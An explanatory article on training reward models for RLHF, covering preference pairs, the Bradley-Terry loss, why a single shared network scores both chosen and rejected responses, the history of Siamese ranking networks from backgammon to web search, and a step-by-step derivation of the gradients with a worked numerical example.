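# Scoring chosen and rejected responses with one shared network in reward-model training

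## Reward models and the preference data they learn from

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and one response to it and returns a score, a single number that is higher for responses people would like better. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which a language model produces responses and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise their scores. The reward model stands in for human judges because paying people to score every response would cost far too much.

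A reward model learns its scoring rule from examples in which someone saw two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. The data come in pairs, but the finished model has to score responses one at a time. The standard solution is to run one network, with the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), on each response separately and train it on the difference between the two scores.

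### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, the response a judge preferred (the chosen response) and the response the judge passed over (the rejected response). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons at OpenAI. Their paid labellers read a Reddit post and picked the better of two short summaries. For a post by a young man nervous about a first date at the beach, the paper prints one machine summary that mentions the nerves and the cycling trip and another that leaves both out. It would be easier to say which summary is better than to decide whether the second deserves a six or a seven out of ten.

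People have trouble grading responses on a steady scale, although grades would give each response its own target and make pairs unnecessary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human judgements of video clips one to two seconds long. They reported from experience, without measuring it, that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also ran a related experiment that removed human inconsistency by using a program in place of the human. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from the program's comparisons still worked much better than one that learned from the true scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method won consistently. Comparisons can therefore have a numerical advantage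 even when human inconsistency isn't a factor, but this depends on the task.

Comparisons are noisy too. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. Many pairs in any such dataset would therefore have the opposite label if another competent judge had labelled them.

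Labellers are often asked how strongly they prefer a response, commonly on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only its direction. He also warns that "chosen" means only the better of the two responses, since both may be correct or both wrong. For a mathematics problem, a program can create a pair without a human judge by matching a response that reaches the right answer with one that doesn't. Longer rankings can also be split into pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

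### What the scores are for

Reinforcement learning is the main application, according to Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a paper from Meta. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes a response; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the bare score $r(x,y)$ for a post $x$ and summary $y$. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

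$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here each $\pi$ is the probability that a policy assigns to the summary, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's text close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Judges preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

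The penalty matters because the score is only an estimate of what people like. When the same team loosened the penalty and optimised harder against an early version of their reward model, quality rose and then fell, until the scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' judgements.

A simpler use is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one without changing any weights. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare their reward model with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference. As n increased, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a lower quality, than those selected by the reward model.

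In both uses the reward model receives one response per call. Nothing in the input tells it which other responses it is up against.

### From text to one number

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, turns a vector into a prediction of the next token. A reward model doesn't need this prediction, so for InstructGPT, OpenAI replaced the unembedding layer with a projection that outputs one number (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The new layer is called the score head, and the rest of the model is called the backbone. Stiennon and colleagues used a model that could already summarise as the backbone and initialised the score head with random weights.

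In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the representation, meaning the vector that the backbone produces at the final token, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the head. The head is tiny. If the representation holds 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 parameters, while the backbone may have billions.

The score is read at the final token because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so only the last vector can reflect the whole response. The last token is usually a special one that marks the end of the text. Nikulkov trained a standard reward model from Qwen3 8B, an open language model, and measured how often it gave the chosen response the higher score. It did so for 90.3% of pairs at the final token, but for only 52.0% halfway through the responses, which is about as good as guessing, because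 the loss had never been applied to its output there.

Reward-model accuracy improves slowly with larger backbones and more data. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Reward models still commonly use a language-model backbone with a score at the final token and a pairwise loss. Nikulkov (April 2026) describes this as the standard recipe, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the standard architecture. An alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that receives instructions for judging, often along with both responses, and writes out a verdict.

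### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To learn from pairs, the network needs a rule that connects two scores to a human choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

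An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. A network's score can be negative, so one writes the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input is only the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

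For a preference pair, the difference that counts is the margin: the score of the chosen response $y_c$ minus the score of the rejected response $y_r$. The model's probability for the judge's actual choice is $\sigma(\text{margin})$. If the $N$ choices in a dataset are independent of one another, the probability of all of them together is the product of $N$ such terms. Maximum likelihood means picking the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. After division by $N$, the result is the Bradley-Terry loss:

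$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_{c,k}) - r(x_k, y_{r,k})\big)$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, with the chosen response as the positive class. Some papers equivalently write the loss for one pair as $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$.

A few values give a feel for it:

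| Margin | Probability of the judge's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |

At a margin of zero, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Moving a pair's margin from −2 to 0 lowers the loss by 1.434, while moving it from 0 to 2 lowers it by only 0.566. The loss grows almost linearly with the size of the mistake for badly misordered pairs and flattens toward zero for well-ordered ones. It never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers it slightly.

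The derivation assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale, and so can't be circular, and that it doesn't matter which annotator judged which pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that real data often break these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues were also concerned about careless errors. A judge may sometimes click the wrong button even when one option is far better, but under the sigmoid the predicted chance of such an error approaches zero as the difference in scores grows. They therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The standard loss for language-model responses does not include this adjustment.

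Binary labels discard how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other, and some developers have tried to recover this information. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a number from the difference between the two responses' scores inside the sigmoid. The number was larger where annotators had stated a clearer preference, so clear cases needed a wider gap in scores. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns from it.

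### One network, two calls

Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step uses the gradient of the loss, a list containing, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass, working backward from the loss through the layers with the chain rule.

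Diagrams of reward-model training tend to show two networks side by side, one above the chosen response and one above the rejected response. The program contains only one:

```
score_chosen   = model(prompt, chosen)
score_rejected = model(prompt, rejected)   # same model, same weights
margin         = score_chosen - score_rejected
loss           = -log(sigmoid(margin))
adjust(model, gradient(loss))
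```

Lambert's example in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, likewise calls one object, `model`, once for each response. The two boxes in the diagram represent these two calls, and the last line of the code updates the single set of weights that both calls use.

Engineers call this arrangement a Siamese network, after Siamese twins. *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (1994) introduced the name for a system that Bromley, Guyon and colleagues developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories to detect forged signatures. The system had two sub-networks joined at their outputs, and training kept their weights identical. Each sub-network turned one signature into a vector, and the joining unit computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The target cosine was 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person and close to −1 if one was a forgery.

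During training, a reward model reduces each response to a score and subtracts one score from the other, so swapping the responses flips the sign of the result. The signature-verification network built by Bromley and colleagues instead measures the angle between the outputs for two signatures, which is the same in either order. Once trained, both systems need only one copy of the network to process a new input. Bromley and colleagues compared that copy's output with a stored model of the signer's earlier signatures, while a reward model in reinforcement learning scores each response without a stored comparison.

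## Why one network scores both responses

The Bradley-Terry loss needs two numbers per preference pair, and two separate networks could supply them. A network $f$ would score the chosen response and a network $g$, with its own weights, would score the rejected one:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f(x,y_c) - g(x,y_r)\big)$$

This looks harmless, but the two networks can bring the loss close to zero without learning anything about text.

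### The bias shortcut

Each network's score head adds a constant, its bias, to every score. If all the other weights in the two heads are zero, $f$ returns its bias $b_f$ for every response, and $g$ returns $b_g$. If $b_f$ exceeds $b_g$ by 5, every pair in the dataset has a margin of 5 and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-5})$, or about 0.0067, even though $f$ gives a good essay and a page of random letters the same score.

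Training is likely to raise $b_f$ and lower $b_g$, because this reduces the loss on every pair, whatever the responses contain, so the adjustments from all the pairs add up. The adjustments that depend on the text differ from pair to pair and partly cancel.

The usual test, accuracy on held-out pairs, wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the test code also sends chosen responses to $f$ and rejected ones to $g$, the accuracy is 100%. The failure appears only when someone uses $f$ alone to pick the best of several responses and finds that they all get the same score.

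Deleting the two biases doesn't reliably help. The representations of different responses can have a component in common, since they all come from the same closing token, and a head can turn that component into a constant. Sharing the backbone but keeping two heads fails as well, because $b_f$ and $b_g$ can still drift apart. With one network for everything, the same bias enters both scores and drops out of the margin:

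$$\big(w^\top h(x,y_c) + b\big) - \big(w^\top h(x,y_r) + b\big) = w^\top\big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big)$$

A shared network that ignores the responses has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693 on every pair. To lower the loss, it has to use some difference between chosen and rejected responses, even if only their length.

Another way to remove the shortcut is to toss a coin for each pair to decide which response goes to $f$. The label then records which network received the chosen response. A constant gap of 5 still gives a loss of 0.0067 on about half the pairs, but 5.0067 on the other half. The average is 2.51, far worse than the 0.693 the networks get with no gap.

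Random assignment still leaves two scoring functions, though. With unlimited data from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, $f$ and $g$ would converge to the same scores, because otherwise the margin would be wrong for some pairs in at least one order. With a finite dataset they will differ somewhat, and a developer who wants one score per response has no good reason to pick $f$ over $g$.

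### Exact reversal requires equal functions

If the two functions disagree even slightly, the two responses' probabilities of winning may not add up to 1. Suppose $f$ gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, while $g$ gives every response 0.1 less than $f$ does. With A in the first network, the margin is $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$, and A's probability of winning is 0.750. With B in the first network, the margin is $1 - 1.9 = -0.9$, and B's probability of winning is 0.289. These probabilities add up to 1.04, but they should add up to exactly 1 because one of the two responses has to win. *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (2025) builds this constraint into its models of contests between players.

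If this constraint holds for every pair among three or more responses to a prompt, then $f$ and $g$ must be the same function on those responses. The proof is short. Leave out the prompt, and take two responses $a$ and $b$. The constraint is

$$\sigma\big(f(a) - g(b)\big) + \sigma\big(f(b) - g(a)\big) = 1$$

Since $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, and the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, the two margins must be exact opposites:

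$$f(a) - g(b) = -\big(f(b) - g(a)\big)$$

Write $d(y) = f(y) - g(y)$ for the disagreement between the networks on a response $y$. Moving everything to one side gives $d(a) + d(b) = 0$. A third response $c$ adds two more equations of the same form:

$$d(a) + d(b) = 0, \qquad d(a) + d(c) = 0, \qquad d(b) + d(c) = 0$$

Adding the equations that contain $a$ and subtracting the remaining one gives $2d(a) = 0$. So $d(a)$ is zero, and therefore so are $d(b)$ and $d(c)$. The same argument holds with any other response in place of $c$, so $f$ and $g$ are equal on all responses.

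If a prompt had only two possible responses, swapping them could exactly reverse the margin even though $f$ and $g$ disagreed on both. For example, if $f(a) = 3$, $g(a) = 2$, $f(b) = 1$ and $g(b) = 2$, the margins are $f(a) - g(b) = 1$ and $f(b) - g(a) = -1$. This exception doesn't matter in practice because a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses.

The proof is about functions, and two networks with different weights can in principle compute the same function. But ordinary training has no mechanism to keep their outputs exactly equal on every possible text. Sharing one set of weights guarantees that a text gets the same score whether it is the chosen or the rejected response.

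### What a single scoring function provides

Scoring both responses with one function has four advantages. Swapping the responses exactly reverses the preference, rankings are always consistent, the function can score a single response on its own when it is used, and every label trains the same function.

Exact reversal is only desirable if the order of the two items carries no information. In *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, Fujii (2023) trained one shared network on pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit won, and its average score rose steadily from 0.06 for images of 0 to 21.85 for images of 9. He then gave the left-hand image an advantage by multiplying its digit by 1.4 and adding 0.1 before the comparison, so that a 7 on the left beat anything on the right. The shared network now predicted only 82.8% of the outcomes correctly, and its scores for 7, 8 and 9 were nearly equal,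 at 11.7, 11.6 and 11.9.

A small extra network that modelled the left-hand advantage raised Fujii's accuracy to 94.6% and spread the scores out again. It needed a direct connection that let the scores bypass it. Without that connection, accuracy was still 93.7%, but the scores were reversed, with 0 at the top. High accuracy on pairs therefore did not guarantee usable scores when the model could transform them freely.

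Labellers may favour whichever response appears first on the screen. The standard training code sorts each pair into chosen and rejected, so it doesn't use screen position. If the screen order is random, this preference adds noise to the labels, but the network can't learn to score responses by their position.

One network scores every response on the same scale, so its rankings are transitive, meaning that if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The margin of A over C is the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, show what this implies for probabilities. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, and they multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A beats C with probability 0.69.

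A model can have exact reversal without transitivity. One design in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* uses a network that takes both players as input. The program runs the network on the pair in each order and subtracts the second output from the first. The difference always changes sign when the players swap places, but the model can still favour rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock.

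In *SortNet*, Rigutini, Papini and colleagues (2023) use a different kind of weight sharing to make the preference reverse when the two documents are swapped. Their network also reads both documents together, and each of its internal units has a twin with the weights for the two documents exchanged. They prove that the preference reverses but say it may not be transitive, so a sorting program that relies on the network can return different rankings depending on the starting order. In their tests this seldom happened, and when it did, the rankings differed by one to five positions in a thousand. Still, a network has to score each item separately to rule out these differences.

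A reward model also needs to score responses separately because, in use, it receives one response per call. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a network given the representations of both responses joined end to end can't compute a reward for one independently of the other. Its preferences also might not reverse when the responses are swapped.

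The last property is that a shared network trains on both responses in every pair. With separate networks $f$ and $g$, if chosen responses always go to $f$, then $f$ never receives a rejected one in training, although it will have to score many bad responses afterward. Random assignment fixes this, but $f$ and $g$ then each process only one response from every pair. When the network is shared, whatever it learns from a response in the rejected position also changes how it scores similar responses in the chosen position. Fujii says the purpose of sharing weights is to make the model rate every item in the same way, which leaves a single rating function at the end.

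It is hard to say how much this improves accuracy. If splitting the responses between two networks had the same effect as halving the data, accuracy would fall by roughly one percentage point, based on the summarisation results of Stiennon and colleagues. This is a guess, but it suggests that the other three properties matter more.

### Backgammon

These arguments are older than the term "Siamese network". Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988) described a neural network that learned to choose backgammon moves. An earlier network of his had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. Like Christiano and colleagues later, he thought people found comparisons more natural than absolute scores. Someone would also have to score every alternative, including the many hopeless ones that a network needs as examples. Recording an expert's games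 is much easier, and each recorded move shows which move the expert considered better than all the other legal ones.

Tesauro worried that a network trained on comparisons would be inconsistent. It might prefer position $a$ to position $b$ when $a$ was on the left and prefer $b$ when the two changed places, or it might prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. His solution was to build the network from two halves with no connections between them, each of which read one board position. He called the weights that led into the two halves W1 and W2, and the weights from the halves to the output W3 and W4. Then he imposed two constraints:

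$$W_1 = W_2, \qquad W_3 = -W_4$$

The constraint on W1 and W2 makes both halves compute the same features. The constraint on W3 and W4 makes those features count in favour of one position and against the other. In reward-model notation, the output depends on the margin, $w^\top h(a) - w^\top h(b)$. Tesauro noted that his program had to store only one half.

He also saw the value of scoring a single position. Backgammon players can offer to double the stakes. To decide whether to do so, they need to know how good their position is, which they can't tell just from knowing which of two moves is better.

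His training data came from 400 games in which he had played both sides. He sorted the positions into five categories, trained a network for each, and set aside 200 positions per category for testing. In the largest and hardest category, the comparison network agreed with his choice of move in 65% of the test positions, compared with 58% for the older network. The comparison network had about 300 weights, far fewer than the older one's 8,000. In the other categories, the results ranged from a gain of six percentage points to a loss of two. The comparison networks won 64% of their games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, up from 59% for the older networks.

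The gain in the largest category is 14 test positions out of 200, so a fair part of it could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that Tesauro changed several things at once. The older network had 651 inputs, with elaborate hand-designed descriptions of each move, and learned from numerical scores for three or four moves per position. The new one had 289 inputs that described only the resulting board, learned from comparisons with every legal alternative, and had no hidden layer. Tesauro suspected that less noise in the training signal accounted for some of the improvement in the new network's worst moves. He reported no results for a comparison network without the constraints on its weights, so we can't tell from his figures what weight sharing contributed.

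### From web search to reward models

Burges and colleagues brought the same design to web search at Microsoft in 2005, with a system called RankNet. They don't cite Tesauro's paper, and they present the idea as a way to learn a ranking without solving a harder problem than necessary. Search engine users care only about the order of the results. Methods that sort documents into fixed grades also have to learn where one grade ends and the next begins, and training on pairs avoids this.

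RankNet learned from pairs but scored one document at a time because, its developers wrote, evaluating pairs "would be prohibitively slow for many applications". A query in their data could return up to 1,000 documents, which need only 1,000 scores but form 499,500 possible pairs. They trained on 384,314 documents, which yielded about 3.5 million pairs. For a pair with a definite order, their loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained the network with a modified form of backpropagation, which a footnote describes as a weight-sharing update for a network like the Siamese one of Bromley and colleagues.

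On unseen queries, RankNet scored 0.488 and the best competing method scored 0.460 on a measure that is higher when the best documents are near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. All of the competitors also used a single scoring function, so this result is evidence for the pairwise loss and neural networks but not for sharing.

The exact conditions for a consistent ranking came later. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, generalised RankNet to a family of models they called DirectRanker. One network $f$ turns each item into a vector, and the model subtracts one vector from the other and passes the difference to a single output unit:

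$$r(a,b) = \tau\big(w^\top (f(a) - f(b))\big)$$

Three conditions together guarantee that $r$ is transitive and reverses its sign when the two items are swapped. Both items must go through identical networks, the output unit must have no bias, and its activation function $\tau$ must satisfy $\tau(-z) = -\tau(z)$ and keep the sign of its input. RankNet is the case $\tau(z) = \tanh(z/2)$, the sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

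The proof defines $g(a) = w^\top f(a)$, so the formula becomes $r(a,b) = \tau(g(a) - g(b))$. Swapping the items flips the sign of $\tau$'s input and therefore of its output. The relation is also transitive, because if $g(a) \ge g(b)$ and $g(b) \ge g(c)$, then $g(a) \ge g(c)$.

The standard reward model that Lambert describes has this form, with $f(a)$ as the representation and $w$ as the score head. The head's own bias is harmless because it cancels in the margin. The theorem excludes a bias added after the subtraction, which would favour whichever response came first.

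Köppel and colleagues conclude from the sign reversal that, with one network, the training code can safely put the better item in the same position every time, because the model would learn nothing new from the reversed pair. With two separate networks, this fixed order opens the bias shortcut. Standard reward-model training code relies on the fixed order when it subtracts the rejected score from the chosen one.

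Köppel and colleagues prove that a large enough network of this form can reproduce any consistent ranking of a finite set of items, so sharing doesn't, in principle, limit which consistent preferences the model can represent. The network cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right ranking or that the ranking will extend well to new items.

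The journal version, *Pairwise learning to rank by neural networks revisited* by Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2025), credits Tesauro with the original design. It also extends the theorem beyond neural networks to any model, provided both items go through identical copies of it. Sun and colleagues, however, treated neural networks as the only workable choice for a Siamese reward model in their experiments. The disagreement is mostly about convenience. Köppel and colleagues suggest decision trees that gradient descent can train, but they tested only neural networks.

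### The missing experiment

A literature search found no experiment that compared shared and separate weights by training reward models or other ranking networks on the same pairs, so the case for sharing rests on the arguments above. A fair test would have to randomly assign the two responses in each pair to the separate networks, because otherwise the bias shortcut would give them a near-perfect but meaningless result.

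Sun and colleagues offer a theoretical result that comes fairly close. They derive an upper limit on the error of the predicted preferences, and this limit shrinks with the number of training pairs $n$ roughly as

$$n^{-s/(s+d)}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a representation and $s$ is larger for smoother reward functions. A network that reads two representations joined end to end has $2d$ in place of $d$. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, this halves the exponent, so an improvement that takes ten times as many pairs with a shared scorer would take about a hundred times as many with the joined input. But the result compares limits, not actual errors, and two separate scoring networks would each still read only $d$ values.

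Sun and colleagues also tested the pairwise loss in over 12,000 training runs. They compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers that ignored the pairing and learned to predict whether each response had won or lost. They used existing reward models in place of human judges. The classifiers generally did better at picking the best of 500 responses, while the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Both methods used one function to score every response, though only the Bradley-Terry models were trained on the difference between two scores.

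## How the gradient of the score difference reaches the shared weights

The loss for a preference pair depends on two scores computed by the same network, so every weight affects the loss through both scores. The gradient of the loss equals the difference between the scores' gradients (chosen minus rejected), multiplied by minus the error term, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the margin.

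### From the loss to the two scores

Write $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $m = r_c - r_r$ for the margin. The loss for one pair is $L = -\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))}{\sigma(m)} = -(1-\sigma(m)) = -e$$

where $e$ is the error term. It is the probability that the model assigns to the outcome the judge did not pick, so it is close to 1 for a badly misordered pair and close to 0 for a well-ordered one.

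Raising the chosen score by a small amount raises the margin by the same amount, and raising the rejected score lowers it by the same amount. The derivatives for the two scores are therefore equal and opposite:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c} = -e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_r} = +e$$

Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, compares these derivatives to forces. Each pair pushes its better document up the list of search results and its worse one down with equal force. A document in several pairs gets the sum of its pushes. If a judge ranks response A above B and B above C, the comparison with A pushes B down and the comparison with C pushes it up. Burges found that summing each document's pushes before backpropagating through the network cut RankNet's training time from nearly quadratic in the number of documents per query to nearly linear.

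### Adding the two passes

Training can't move a score directly. It can only change weights, and any weight $\theta_k$ took part in both passes through the network. The chain rule has one term for each pass:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c}\frac{\partial r_c}{\partial \theta_k} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_r}\frac{\partial r_r}{\partial \theta_k} = -e\left(\frac{\partial r_c}{\partial \theta_k} - \frac{\partial r_r}{\partial \theta_k}\right)$$

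Collecting these derivatives for all the weights gives the full gradient:

$$\nabla L = -e\,(\nabla r_c - \nabla r_r)$$

The terms add because both passes use the same weight. If each pass had its own copy, changing one copy would alter the chosen score, and changing the other would alter the rejected score. Changing the shared weight is the same as changing both copies together, so the loss gradient for that weight is the sum of the gradients for the two copies. PyTorch does this addition automatically when the code calls the same model twice.

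With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, e\,(\nabla r_c - \nabla r_r)$$

With two separate networks, the two terms would not be added together, because the network for chosen responses would receive only the first and the network for rejected responses only the second. This is how their biases drift apart in the bias shortcut.

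### The score head

The score is $r = w^\top h + b$, so its gradient with respect to the head's weights $w$ is just the representation $h$, and its derivative with respect to the bias $b$ is 1. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\nabla_w L = -e\,(h_c - h_r), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -e\,(1 - 1) = 0$$

Features with the same value in both representations cancel in the gradient for the head's weights. If the fifth number in both vectors is 3.2, this pair contributes no gradient to the head's fifth weight, however wrong the model's ranking is. The bias acts like the weight on a feature that equals 1 for every text, so its gradient is always zero. It keeps its starting value throughout training unless another part of the training method, such as weight decay, changes it.

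*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the length of the head's gradient is the error term times the representation distance. Two pairs with the same error can therefore produce steps of very different sizes.

### The backbone

Xie and colleagues also write out the gradient for the backbone's weights $\phi$. Let $J_c$ be the Jacobian of the chosen response's representation, a table of how fast each number in the representation changes with each backbone weight. Let $J_r$ be the same table for the rejected response. Then

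$$\nabla_\phi L = -e\,(J_c - J_r)^\top w$$

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each score by the head's weights $w$ to get the gradient at that response's representation. It then multiplies this by the Jacobian of the representation with respect to the backbone's weights to get the gradient for those weights. Both responses use the same $w$, with a positive sign for the chosen response and a negative sign for the rejected one.

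A backbone weight gets no gradient from a pair only if changing it would change both scores at the same rate. If two different responses have identical final representations, the head gets no gradient, but the backbone still can. The network can compute the same vector through different intermediate activations, so the Jacobians of that vector with respect to the backbone weights can differ.

Burges and colleagues worked out the same subtraction layer by layer for RankNet. Take a network with one hidden layer, where $x_n$ is an input, $v_{mn}$ is the weight from that input to hidden unit $m$, $a_m$ is the unit's output, and $u_m$ is the weight from there to the score. With the subscripts $c$ and $r$ for the better and worse documents, their equations become

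$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_m} = \delta_r\, a_{r,m} - \delta_c\, a_{c,m}$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{mn}} = \delta_{r,m}\, x_{r,n} - \delta_{c,m}\, x_{c,n}$$

Each $\delta$ is a backward signal. At the output, $\delta_c$ is the error term times the slope of the output unit's activation function on the chosen pass. At hidden unit $m$, $\delta_{c,m}$ is $\delta_c$ times $u_m$ times the slope of that unit's activation function. The signals for the rejected pass have the same definitions. Each term on the right is a backward signal times a forward value, as in ordinary backpropagation for one document. The program runs both documents through the network, stores the values and slopes from each, and then subtracts one document's term from the other's.

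The bias gradients have the same form but omit the forward values. The gradient is $\delta_r - \delta_c$ for the output bias and $\delta_{r,m} - \delta_{c,m}$ for the bias of hidden unit $m$. A reward model has a linear output, so both output slopes are 1 and the output bias gradient is zero. The RankNet equations also allow a curved output function, whose slopes can differ between the two documents. When they do, the output bias has a nonzero gradient. Hidden-unit biases usually have nonzero gradients with either type of output.

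The chosen and rejected inputs to a reward model contain the same prompt. Without random dropout, the vectors at the prompt's positions are identical in the two passes, because each depends only on the tokens up to that point. The backward signals differ because the prompt affects each score through different response tokens. The gradient from a prompt position is the shared forward value times the difference between the two backward signals, which is rarely zero. Training on a pair can therefore change how the backbone processes the prompt, even though both responses answer the same one.

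### A worked example

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the length in hundreds of words. Both responses are on the same topic, but the chosen one has 200 words and the rejected one has 100, so $h_c = (1, 2)$ and $h_r = (1, 1)$. The head's weights are $(0.5, -0.4)$, its bias is zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the backbone stays fixed.

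The chosen response scores $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ and the rejected one $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. The margin is −0.4, so the model has the order wrong. The loss is 0.913 and the error term is 0.599. The two passes contribute the following to the gradient:

| | Topic weight | Length weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pass | −0.599 | −1.197 | −0.599 |
| Rejected pass | +0.599 | +0.599 | +0.599 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.599 | 0 |

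Only the length weight changes. It moves from −0.4 to $-0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.599 = -0.101$. A second step on the same pair raises it to 0.162, which puts the responses in the right order:

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen score | −0.3 | 0.299 | 0.824 |
| Rejected score | 0.1 | 0.399 | 0.662 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.101 | 0.162 |
| Loss | 0.913 | 0.745 | 0.615 |

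The margin equals the length weight throughout, because the responses differ by one unit of length and nothing else.

Two separate heads that started from the same weights would reduce the loss much faster. After one step, the head for chosen responses would have weights $(0.799, 0.199)$ and a bias of 0.299, and the head for rejected responses would have weights $(0.201, -0.699)$ and a bias of −0.299. The scores would be 1.496 and −0.798, which gives a margin of 2.29 and a loss of 0.096. But the biases would have moved apart, and so would the topic weights, even though both responses have the same topic. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the bias shortcut, which here also works through the shared topic feature.

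### Why both scores rose

With the shared head, the rejected response's score rose from 0.1 to 0.399, although the loss pushes it down. The step made the length weight less negative, and because both responses have some length, both scores rose, with the longer response's score rising more.

The general rule comes from a first-order approximation, which ignores effects that shrink with the square of the learning rate. The change in a score is then the inner product of its gradient with the change in the weights. Write $g_c = \nabla r_c$ and $g_r = \nabla r_r$. The weights change by $\eta e (g_c - g_r)$, so

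$$\Delta r_c \approx \eta e\left(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\right)$$

$$\Delta r_r \approx \eta e\left(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

The squared norm of a response's score gradient gives the effect of that response's own term in the update on its score. The inner product of the two responses' gradients gives the effect of the other response's term, which changes the score because the responses share weights. If the inner product were zero, the chosen score would rise and the rejected score would fall.

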